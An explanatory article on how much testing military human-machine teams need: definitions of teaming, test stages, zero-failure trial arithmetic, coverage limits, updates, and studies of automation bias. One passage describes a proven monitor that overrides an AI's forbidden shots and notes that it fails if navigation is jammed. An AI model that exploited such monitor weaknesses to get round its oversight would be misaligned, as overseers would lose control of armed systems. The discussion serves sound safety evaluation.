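# How much testing is enough before a military human-machine team is deployed

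## What is a military human-machine team, and how is one tested?

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines that share a task and adjust to each other. Some authors call it a human-autonomy team. The machine may be an aircraft, a ground vehicle or a program on an analyst's screen. In *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence department's technology centre, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) trace the military interest partly to losses in recent wars, which push armies towards large numbers of cheap machines. They also point to the limits of attention, because a person steering many machines at once soon has too much to watch.

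A simple case is MAGIC CARPET, which helps United States Navy pilots land on aircraft carriers. A carrier landing ordinarily takes hundreds of tiny corrections. With MAGIC CARPET the pilot holds the flight path, the computer handles the other adjustments, and the number of corrections drops to single digits. Julie Obenauer Motley, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, uses it to show that military teaming already exists, in Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*. (Her essay carries no date. It shares wording with a briefing of April 2021, so it is probably later than that.)

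In the more ambitious "loyal wingman" concept, a pilot in a crewed aircraft directs a handful of fairly cheap uncrewed ones, which can fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, identified active programmes in the United States, Australia, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Turkey and India.

In other cases the machine is only software. The Pentagon's Project Maven flags objects in surveillance footage for an analyst, who decides which ones matter. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer example, the Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. Its AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing,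 operational evaluation and oversight" for it, a promise that doesn't specify how much testing.

### Tool or teammate

Some people would not count all of these as teams. Motley quotes two sets of criteria. One comes from *Machines as teammates*, by Seeber, Bittner and colleagues, who needed a shared definition for a 2018 survey of collaboration researchers. Their machine teammate draws inferences and new insights from information, finds evidence that bears on people's assumptions, can "debate the validity of propositions", proposes solutions to unstructured problems and takes part in decisions with humans. The definition is not much help as a checklist for testers, and the survey was meant to make respondents imagine a future. It opened with a fictional AI weather expert arguing over where to send a repair robot during a hurricane.

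The other set matches word for word a briefing by Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) in *DATAWorks 2021*. They work at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organisation, and wrote for the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent office that oversees operational tests. They count a machine as a teammate only if it pursues the same goal as the people, affects the current state of the problem and coordinates its actions with theirs. In their account, tools "handle inputs, not goals", need direct instruction before they act, and complete only the functions assigned to them.

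The two lists classify the examples differently. MAGIC CARPET takes the pilot's inputs and does its assigned job without debating anything, so it looks like a tool on either list, even though Motley offers it as a human-machine team. A wingman could plausibly meet IDA's three conditions without offering an argument. By contrast, an agent that drafts options for a commander does much of what Seeber and colleagues describe, but it is debatable whether it affects the state of anything while a human has to approve every option.

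Whether human-machine teams have ever been tested depends on what counts as a team. Wojton and colleagues wrote in 2021 that human-machine teams had never undergone test and evaluation. Motley writes that early versions, such as airline autopilots, are already in wide use. Airlines do not fly untested autopilots, so both statements can be true only if they use "team" in different senses. Within a year, IDA was itself using the term more loosely. In *DATAWorks 2022*, Lillard, Wilkins and colleagues (2022) require only that at least one human and one machine work together towards common objectives.

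Later authors still disagree about what counts as a human-machine team. Rickli and colleagues describe a "deep definitional crisis" and would reserve the word "team" for partners that share a picture of the task, communicate in both directions and swap duties as circumstances change. On their scale, Maven is somewhere between a tool and a collaboration, and the loyal wingman is closer to a team but still falls short. They object that the British Ministry of Defence's description, the "effective integration" of humans, AI and robotics into warfighting systems, would cover any drone operator whose software recognises targets. Nurkin and Siegel, by contrast, want the Pentagon to widen its definitions to include decision-support software. According to the Department of Defense's *Human Machine Teaming 2030 2040, Redefining the Continuum*, the department had published no definition of its own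 when that study appeared.

*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) probably makes the most useful distinction for testing. In a team, a feedback loop between human and machine changes the behaviour of both. Artillery has no such loop, because the gunner knows what the gun can do and, errors aside, can predict the result. A drone that classifies targets on its own gives its operator information that may change her next decision, and her decision changes what the drone does next. Wojton and colleagues take a compatible view of testing, writing that existing methods describe people using tools well enough, but that a team needs measurements of each member and of the team as a unit. An office can therefore justify a shorter test plan if it calls its new system a tool rather than a teammate.

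### From the test range to the release decision

The testing process is usually abbreviated as TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Testing means collecting data on a system under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging that data against stated criteria. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that it serves its purpose. A system can pass verification but fail validation. Seeber and colleagues mention an experiment in which expert polygraph examiners worked with an AI to detect deception. The AI challenged the examiners' decisions, but they disregarded its correct recommendations and their accuracy did not improve. Testing only the AI's answers would not have revealed this problem.

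Developmental testing comes first, during design. Engineers look for faults and check specifications, usually starting with components and working up to the assembled system. For a wingman, that might mean running the vision software on stored images, then the flight controls in a simulator, then a whole aircraft over a range. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the Department of Defense's guidebook for this stage, calls for testers to examine human-machine teaming and calibrated trust this early because problems found late are costly to fix. Trust is calibrated when people rely on the machine about as much as its performance warrants. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) noted that methods for designing systems around their users had by then seen limited use with human-AI teams.

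Operational testing follows. Typical users, not the engineers who built the system, operate it under realistic conditions. Testers judge whether the system is effective, meaning a unit can accomplish its mission with it, and suitable, meaning the unit can maintain it, train people on it and depend on it in the field. For a human-machine team, this is often the first time an ordinary pilot and a finished aircraft do the real job together.

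Then someone has to decide whether to release the system. Richard and colleagues separate this decision from testing and evaluation because whoever makes it also weighs operational need, cost and schedule, and typically sits outside the test organisation. For example, a tester can report that a team misidentified four vehicles in a hundred, but the data cannot settle whether that is acceptable when a unit at the front has nothing better. Richard and colleagues treat the decision to field as ongoing for AI agents that retain memory between sessions, because these agents can drift away from the version that testers examined.

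In an example of Motley's, an operator hears that her machine teammate is 90% accurate. Suppose testers ran 90 trials in clear weather and 10 in fog, and the machine got every clear trial right and every foggy one wrong. The 90% figure is then correct but useless to a unit about to work in fog.

Coverage is the share of possible operating conditions, and combinations of them, that a system's tests represent. These imaginary trials covered fog, but not fog at night with a tired operator. Complete coverage is not achievable for autonomous systems because inputs, memory contents, missions and courses of action can combine in too many ways. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, also at IDA, call this a "state-space explosion".

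The operating envelope is the set of conditions and tasks for which there is evidence that the system performs acceptably, here, clear weather. Deployability is whether a system may be released for operational use, and with what limits, such as a ban on use in fog. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where, against whom and on whose authority the military may use force. A commander who knows the operating envelope could write these rules to fit it, for instance by requiring a person to confirm every target by eye once visibility drops.

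### The missing standard

TEVV is supposed to establish whether a human-machine team is deployable and what rules should govern it. Motley's central complaint is that there is no standard for "how much or what kinds of TEV&V are sufficient" to decide either question. She writes about rules in general, but when the system is armed, people's lives depend on the rules of engagement.

She cites no survey of existing standards, so the claim rests on her own knowledge of the field. Later work partly supports it. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 test and evaluation practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They concluded that the documented record cannot support broad claims about how agentic systems (AI that pursues a goal over many steps, with its own tools and memory) will behave once in service. But they could see only public documents, and they did little to assess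 the human operator's ability to supervise the system.

"No standard" can mean three different things, and people who repeat the complaint often run them together.

Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2020), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, reviewed the field and found no agreed set of benchmark metrics. Wojton and colleagues list dozens of candidates, which they sort into capability (what the team is able to do), interaction (how its members coordinate) and performance (what results). They imagine a rescue in which a drone finds survivors in a collapsed building, a robot pulls them out and a medic treats them. Counting the survivors is easy, but it is much harder to score how well the drone chose where to search, or whether the three together put the worst injured first. A team that does badly on both might still bring everyone out alive if the mission is easy,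 so Wojton and colleagues insist that mission outcomes alone will not reveal its weaknesses. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, were still calling for standardised benchmarks and evaluation protocols. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes another list of metrics, along with a plan to reserve trials with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment.

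It can also mean that there is no agreed threshold. Even if every armed force measured the share of proposed targets that analyst and software together get wrong, one force might accept one error in a hundred and another only one in a thousand. Each would also have to state how sure it wanted to be of the measured error rate, and greater certainty requires more trials. Researchers tend not to say what error rate or level of certainty is acceptable. Richard and colleagues say explicitly that they only characterise a system and that the fielding authority decides whether it is acceptable.

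Finally, it can mean that nobody has the agreed authority to set the threshold. An official who approves a system decides only for that system, but a standard would also bind later programmes. Whoever wrote it would need the authority to refuse people who want their equipment quickly, and better metrics would not provide that. The problem is harder among allies, because each nation has its own rules of engagement and authorisation structure. In one scenario in Richard and colleagues, several nations' AI systems feed a single coalition-level system, whose output supports decisions that each country carries out through its own chain of command.

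## How do testers calculate how much testing is enough?

In 1994 the Military Operations Research Society and the International Test and Evaluation Association brought together officials, test engineers and academics for a three-day symposium called "How Much Testing Is Enough?" Its chairs said it may have produced more questions than answers. IDA's *"How Much Testing is Enough?" 25 Years Later* (Wojton, Avery and Simpson, 2019) rated American progress in the nine areas that the symposium had discussed. It found substantial progress in statistical methods, simulation, and the pooling of data from different tests, and moderate progress in four other areas. It found minimal progress in tying early technology demonstrations to later tests and in finding out what testing costs.

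The 1994 report mentioned neither AI nor autonomy, so AI appears in a separate table of newer problems. The reviewers rated progress there "minimal" too, though these ratings are their own judgement and they add that minimal does not mean none. In all three areas that went well, testers could treat a test as a sample and apply statistics to it. Those statistics rest on assumptions that often don't hold for an AI-enabled machine.

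### Trials without a failure

Suppose a drone must recognise a certain kind of vehicle at least 90% of the time. The simplest plan is to run a fixed number of trials and accept the drone only if it gets every one right.

If the required success rate is R, a drone that just meets it has probability R of passing one trial, R × R of passing two in a row, and Rⁿ of passing n in a row. A worse drone has a smaller chance of passing them all, so if n is large enough, it will probably fail at least one trial.

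Testers decide how large a chance of error to tolerate by choosing a confidence level, C. At 90% confidence they accept a one-in-ten chance that a drone right at the limit passes anyway, so Rⁿ can be at most 1 − C. Solving for n gives the zero-failure rule:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

When R and C are both 90%, divide ln(0.1), which is −2.303, by ln(0.9), which is −0.1054. The result is 21.9, so the drone needs 22 straight successes. The table gives the number for other values of R and C.

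| Success rate to show | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of trials needed, whereas raising the required success rate from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by ten. At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the acceptable failure rate.

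A confidence level of 95% means that if testers repeated the whole series of tests many times, the bound they calculated each time would be true at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this particular drone has a 95% chance of being good enough.

The same arithmetic works for equipment whose use is measured in hours rather than trials. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning* gives the example of a howitzer that must have a 75% chance of completing an 18-hour mission without failure. If failures come at a constant rate, that means an average of 62.5 hours between failures. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 187 hours of testing without a failure, about three times that average. Many programmes used to set the length of reliability tests with a "factor of three" rule like this. According to Wojton and colleagues, the rule has a basis in statistical risk, but the risks are very high,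 and most testers who relied on it had not fully understood or consciously chosen them.

The zero-failure rule holds only if the trials are independent, the machine stays the same throughout, and the trial conditions are a fair sample of those in service. Independence is easy to overlook. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues warn in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018) that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. If 59 identical drones each fly once over the same patch of desert on the same morning, the result is closer to one trial than to 59.

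### Two ways to be wrong

The 22-trial plan guards against fielding a bad drone, but it can also lead testers to reject good ones. A drone with a true success rate of 95%, comfortably above the requirement, has only a 32% chance of completing 22 trials without a failure, so testers would reject it about two times in three.

Statisticians call the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Here the armed force is the consumer, though it also loses out if a good system never arrives. To reduce both risks, testers have to run more trials and permit some failures. STAT T&E COE, a Pentagon centre that lends statisticians to weapons programmes, gives an example in *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* (2013). In the example, a good system works 90% of the time and a bad one 80%. If testers run 86 trials and allow up to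 12 failures, each risk is about 10%.

Under the zero-failure rule, 11 trials would give the same protection against the bad system, but the good system would fail the test 69% of the time. The other 75 trials are almost entirely for reducing the chance of rejecting a good system.

Testers can sometimes use fewer tests by checking the results after each one and stopping once the answer is clear. *The Number of Tests Needed to Detect an Increase in the Proportion*, a 1992 article by Telford on missile testing, compared this sequential approach with a fixed plan for detecting a rise in the share of defective missiles from 15% to 40%. The fixed plan took nine missiles, while the sequential plan took about five on average, with similar error rates. Sequential testing is an obvious candidate when each test destroys an expensive missile.

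Testers usually want to know what makes a system perform better or worse, as well as whether it passes. To find out, they use designed experiments, in which they vary several conditions together according to a plan. Suppose they have 16 flights to measure the effects of fog, darkness and long range. They could fly four in easy conditions and four with each difficulty on its own, which would measure each effect by comparing four flights with four. Or they could fly two in each of the eight possible combinations of conditions. Eight flights would then be in fog and eight in clear air, with the same split for darkness and range, so each comparison would use twice as much data. The second plan also tests combinations such as fog at night, which the first leaves out.

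Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. If a drone succeeds 90% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in fog, testers need about 32 trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If fog cuts the success rate only to 80%, they need about 200 in each. A test big enough to detect the larger drop can therefore be far too small to detect the smaller one, which is still serious.

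Designed experiments are the main success story in the 2019 review. DOT&E began pushing them in 2009, and the Pentagon ran about 500 courses on statistics and experimental design between 2007 and 2019. In one set of vibration tests for a missile carried by the F-35 fighter, the contractor's chief engineer estimated that a designed experiment had saved $15 million. But Wojton and colleagues also warn that testers may leave an important condition out of the plan, and more trials won't reduce that risk. For example, a test that compares only fog with clear air won't reveal a weakness to dust, however high its statistical power.

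### Where do R and C come from?

Somebody must choose the success rate and the acceptable risks before any of these calculations can start, because statistics can only show how many trials a choice requires. DOT&E writes that it has "no default criteria for acceptable test risks" and expects each programme to justify its own. The British approach is similar. According to the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems' *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, the customer and the supplier agree on the parameters of a test. They cannot agree on zero risk, because that would require an infinitely long test.

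Telford recommends setting the probability of each error according to its consequences. If one mistake is much worse than the other, it should have a small probability and the other can have a larger one. This is sensible, but someone has to compare the consequences. A vision system that is right 95% of the time might miss one enemy vehicle in twenty, or it might mark one ambulance in twenty as an enemy vehicle. The zero-failure rule gives 59 trials in both cases, even though the consequences differ.

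A badly chosen requirement can also make a test unreasonably long. In one DOT&E example, a bomb must have a 99% chance of completing a two-hour flight without a fault. That equates to an average of 199 hours between failures, although no single bomb will ever fly for even 50 hours. Lowering the requirement to 95% reduces the average to 39 hours, which would make the test about a fifth as long without changing the bomb.

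In principle, testers could use economics to decide when to stop, continuing until one more trial would cost more than the mistakes it was likely to prevent. Participants in the 1994 symposium hoped for something like this, and DOT&E started building a database of test costs, but nobody finished it. When IDA tried to find the cost of operational testing for a single decoy missile, it got $10 million from the programme's test plan and $54.8 million from its own accounting. The benefits are even harder to price. Wojton and colleagues observed that programmes seemed simply to run cybersecurity tests for "the usual time".

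A requirement of 59 trials in a test plan is correctly calculated from two numbers that people chose, often by precedent or negotiation, so it is less objective than it looks.

### What an average hides

R is an average over the conditions the testers used, so the machine in Motley's Brookings example could be "90% accurate" and still fail every time in fog. If a unit operating in fog 40% of the time used that machine, its success rate would be 60% × 1 + 40% × 0, or 60%.

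With 90 successes in 100 trials, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 84%. That is a fair statement for the mix of weather on the test range. More trials in the same mix would estimate that rate more precisely, but not the rate in the weather where the team will be deployed. An enemy who learned that the team fails in fog could reduce its success rate to zero by moving only when it is foggy.

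If testers record the visibility in every trial, they can report the results for each condition separately, and each unit can weight them by its own weather. But a separate claim about each condition needs its own evidence. Showing a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence takes 59 trials without a failure, so showing it separately for clear air, fog, rain and snow takes 236.

The amount of testing needed is much harder to calculate when nobody knows which condition matters. Wojton and colleagues describe a vehicle that has to find the edge of the road. The ground beside most roads is higher than the road, so an AI might learn to look for a rise in the ground. It would do well on test roads with a bank or a pavement, but fail on a road with flat edges. A tester who recorded only weather, light and speed would have no reason to suspect this problem.

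### More conditions than anyone can test

Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Suppose ten factors could affect a drone (visibility, light, terrain and so on) and each has four levels, giving 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one trial a minute, day and night, testing each combination once would take about two years. By the zero-failure rule, a single success shows, at 95% confidence, only that the machine works at least 5% of the time. Running 59 trials of each combination would take nearly 118 years.

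Software testers can cut this down with pairwise testing, in which every pair of levels from different factors appears together in at least one run (fog with darkness, darkness with forest, forest with fog), instead of testing every combination of all ten factors. Ten factors make 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so there are 720 pairs of levels to cover. Each run covers 45 of them, so any plan needs at least 16 runs, and a few dozen are enough in practice.

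Pairwise testing can reduce a million runs to a few dozen because it assumes that failures depend on at most two factors. If the drone fails only in fog, at night, over snow, a plan of 30 runs could miss the failure, because it can include at most 3,600 of the ten factors' 7,680 three-way combinations. Pairwise testing also assumes that if the machine fails in some combination, it will fail every time. This is reasonable for ordinary software, and Wojton and colleagues recommend the method for deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. It is less reasonable for a machine with noisy sensors, and even less so for a team, since one operator may catch an error that another misses.

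Ten factors is also a low estimate. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) lists ten for the weather alone, from humidity to the angle of the sun. Terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and friendly forces add more. The guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations. It gives no calculation, but the range is believable, because fifteen factors with four levels each make about a billion combinations, and twenty make about a trillion.

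A large number of possible situations does not by itself rule out sampling. Pollsters can describe a country of millions with a sample of about a thousand, but they have a good idea of who the voters are. Sparrow and colleagues argue that nobody knows how often an autonomous system will meet each situation, even before an enemy starts to interfere, so testers have no population from which to draw a fair sample.

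Their other reason is that results at the tested points may not hold between them. A gun that hits its target at five kilometres and at ten will very probably hit at seven, because the physics changes smoothly with range. Designed experiments depend on that smoothness, but an AI system can respond quite differently to two situations that look almost the same to a person. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that designed experiments cannot guarantee adequate coverage of such a system. They think the number of possible states grows even faster when the system shares the work with people.

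Engineers know that a Doppler radar finds fast-moving vehicles easily but may be unable to distinguish a stationary one from its background, so they can run most of their trials on the cases likely to cause trouble. Many autonomous systems have no comparable theory of which problems are easy and which are hard.

Sparrow and colleagues base this argument on how the systems work, not on an experiment measuring how much a designed test misses. They also say that a machine that applies a simple threshold to one sensor, as anti-lock brakes do, poses no new problem for testers. Designed experiments can still be useful without providing a guarantee, and the Department of Defense still recommends them for autonomous systems as a way to get the most information from a limited number of trials. Both positions can be right, because a well-designed experiment finds more faults than a careless one of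 the same size, but when it finds none, testers can't reliably estimate how many remain.

Wojton and colleagues suggest that testers first run exploratory experiments to learn how the system makes its decisions, including which features it relies on, and only then design a test of how well it performs. They compare skipping the first step to planning flight tests when nobody understands aerodynamics. This seems the right order, but they admit that no technique exists to determine how much exploration is enough.

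### Proving that something almost never happens

Some failures are so bad that 95% or even 99.9% reliability would be far too low. To show with 95% confidence that a machine attacks its own side less than once in a million missions, testers would need about three million missions without an incident. Sparrow and colleagues note that the Pentagon fields systems containing explosives only after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million, or one in ten million, and that nobody could establish such figures by testing.

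Software engineers identified these limits long before the current interest in military AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical testing of programs whose failure could kill people would take an impractical amount of time. Models that extrapolate from the rate at which engineers find and fix faults did not solve the problem. Civil aviation's usual target for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that at 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand.

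Evidence of reliability builds up slowly. If a tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a system run for 1,000 hours without a fault, the chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without one is only about one half.

Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars were no more deadly, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. Car makers can collect miles on public roads, but an air force in peacetime has no combat missions from which to collect equivalent data.

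The usual reply is that nobody relies on live trials alone. Simulation, mathematical proof and data from earlier tests can each add evidence, but only to a limited extent.

Testers can run far more trials in simulation than they can live. The Department of Defense describes simulators that run faster than real time and could put an autonomous system through trillions of scenarios. The 2,995 trials for a 99.9% success rate would be easy to run, but they would only show that the system succeeds that often in the simulator. If the simulated fog is too thin or the simulated enemy too predictable, extra runs repeat the same error. Testers have to check the simulator against live data, and Wojton and colleagues warn that collecting enough of it can cost as much as testing the system live. The Department of Defense's position is that simulation complements live tests but does not replace them. The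 human half of a team is also difficult to simulate.

Engineers can also use mathematical proof. They write down a property in mathematical form and show that a design satisfies it in every possible case, including those nobody would have thought to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends these formal methods alongside physical testing. They suit rules that engineers can state exactly, such as "never release a weapon outside this area". Engineers can't state a rule like "never mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier" in this way, because nobody can define an ambulance exactly in terms of the pixels in an image.

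One promising use of proof is to verify a simple monitor that watches a complicated AI and steps in when it breaks a rule. Suppose the AI tries to fire outside the permitted area once in a thousand missions, and engineers put the chance that the monitor contains any relevant fault at one in a thousand. The chance that a forbidden shot gets through on a given mission is then at most about one in a million, which no feasible test of the AI alone could have shown. The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the AI when a validated monitor is on board. However, the figure for the monitor is a judgement about the quality of a proof, and it's hard to check. The monitor also needs accurate data on the aircraft's position, so it could fail if the navigation signal is jammed, even if the proof is flawless.

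Pooling uses data from trials already run. DOT&E compares two test plans for a vehicle, each allowing one failure and a 10% risk of accepting a bad design. The classical plan needs 7,780 miles of driving and still has a 58% chance of rejecting a good vehicle. A Bayesian plan, which combines the new results with prior information, needs 2,940 miles and cuts that chance to 5%. Similarly, by pooling data across the ten kinds of vehicle in the Army's Stryker family, analysts could estimate the reliability even of those that had not broken down during testing.

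Earlier data can reduce the amount of testing needed only if they measure the same thing as the operational test. DOT&E tells programmes not to pool all their data and take an average, and to score failures in development by the same rules as in operational testing. In the competition to build the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, for example, only one of the three companies reached its reliability goal, and it had scored failures during development by the definition that the operational test would use.

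These methods probably make many impractical tests practical when the requirement is around 95% or 99%, but they are not enough for extremely rare failures. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini examined what each kind of evidence could support and found that combining them raised the level of reliability that engineers could justify, but not to the levels that the most critical systems require. Armed forces that field such systems anyway are relying on engineering judgement for the reliability that the evidence can't justify.

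### When the machine changes

Every calculation so far assumes that the machine in service is the one that testers examined. A howitzer changes slowly, and its makers can usually say which parts are new. Developers can change an AI model more quickly, and the effects are harder to trace. Retraining a vision system to cope with fog may alter millions of its internal values at once. The system may improve on average but get some pictures wrong that it used to get right.

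Motley writes in her Brookings essay that models which learn can change so fundamentally that earlier testing may no longer be relevant. The Department of Defense also lists the rapid pace of changes as one reason testers struggle to generalise from particular results. On a strict reading, testers would have to restart their count of successful trials after an update.

Wojton and colleagues are more relaxed about updates in general, and write that data from an older version can inform the assessment of a new one. Testers can include the older data with the same Bayesian methods that help with pooling. For example, they might give each old trial half the weight of a new one. The old version's 59 successes would then count as 29.5, and 30 new successes would be enough to reach 59. But half may be too little weight if the update is a new radio in the same drone, and far too much if it is a retrained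 model. Testers can't work out the right weight from the old results, because those contain no information about the new version.

Testers can also rerun the old trials on the new model, which takes little work if they have stored the images. This catches any stored case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. It won't catch new errors in situations outside the stored set, or show whether operators who learned how the old version behaves will misjudge the new one. Evidence can also go out of date without a model update, for instance when the enemy changes its camouflage.

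If testers start again with each version, the interval between updates limits the success rate they can demonstrate. A range that could run 50 trials a week would need 60 weeks to complete the 2,995 trials for a 99.9% success rate. With a new model every 13 weeks, each version would get 650 trials. Even if all of them succeeded, testers could demonstrate a success rate of only 99.5% at 95% confidence. With a new model every four weeks, each version would get 200 trials, and the limit would fall to 98.5%.

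## Why do tests of the machine not show how the team will perform?

In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI. The AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. Together they were right 69% of the time, less often than the AI alone. The same researchers also had people classify pictures of birds with an AI that was again 73% accurate. People alone scored 81%, and with the AI's help they scored 90%. Because the AI's accuracy was the same on both tasks, testing it alone would not have shown this difference in how the teams performed.

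Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of 106 experiments like these, published between 2020 and mid-2023. They compared each team with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, though they did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone.

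The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. A human made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the machine. That would explain the hotel reviews, though they did not test it directly.

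Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but trailed the person or AI working alone, whichever did better, by 0.35. The estimated shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so teams may not have got worse. The new estimate also rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experimenters measured the AI by itself. Teams did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this still needs to be tested in a controlled experiment.

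### What a machine test leaves out

Some simple arithmetic shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a machine's recommendation is right with probability a. The operator accepts a right recommendation with probability c, and catches and corrects a wrong one with probability d. Then:

team accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × d

Testing the machine alone gives an estimate of a, but it gives no information about c or d.

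Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, point out that a team with a 95% reliable AI may be less reliable than a team with a 90% reliable one, if the first team's operator struggles to make up for the AI's failures. Suppose, in a hypothetical example not taken from the paper, that operators of the 95% machine correct only 10% of its errors and wrongly reject 2% of its good recommendations. The team is then right 93.6% of the time. If operators of the 90% machine correct 70% of its errors and wrongly reject 1% of its good recommendations, their team is right 96.1% of the time. An armed force that compared only the machines' test scores would buy the one that produces the less reliable team.

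The formula also shows why it is hard for a person to improve on a very good machine. If the machine is right 97% of the time, an operator who wrongly rejects 2% of its good recommendations has to catch about 65% of the bad ones for the team to be as accurate as the machine alone.

The 97% comes from a US Air Force experiment held in Las Vegas in September 2025, the third of its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software and military planners each drew up courses of action. According to the Air Force, 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, and it produced them in under a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training doesn't typically cover this kind of scenario, so the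 planners may have been at a disadvantage.

The software's results were less favorable in the previous sprint. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that AI had produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that not all of them would work. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is more than any commander could read.

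These are called experiments in human-machine teaming, but the headline figures compare machines with people. No figure shows how well planners do when they choose among the machine's plans, and that would have to be measured. Judging a plan may be much easier than writing one, so the 48% doesn't mean that planners would choose badly.

In May 2026 the Air Force and Space Force ran a related two-week experiment called MASH. A captain who took part said his team now finished five or six tasks an hour instead of one, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍* (2026). This is one participant's account of speed, and it does not show whether the decisions were good.

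### Relying too much and too little

An operator with a low d relies on the machine too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it takes two forms: acting on a machine's wrong advice, and failing to act because the machine gave no warning. An operator with a low c relies on the machine too little, which is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, relied on advice when identifying aircraft. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten timed ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, either an AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer.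 The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching after the AI's advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to defer than none. Switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these percentages measure willingness to defer, not error.

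Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. About half of the advice was wrong, so when participants received wrong advice, cadets switched to it roughly 8% of the time and civilians 18%.

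Military training may be the reason, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The gap in behaviour remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which suggests that skill doesn't fully explain it. They surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part.

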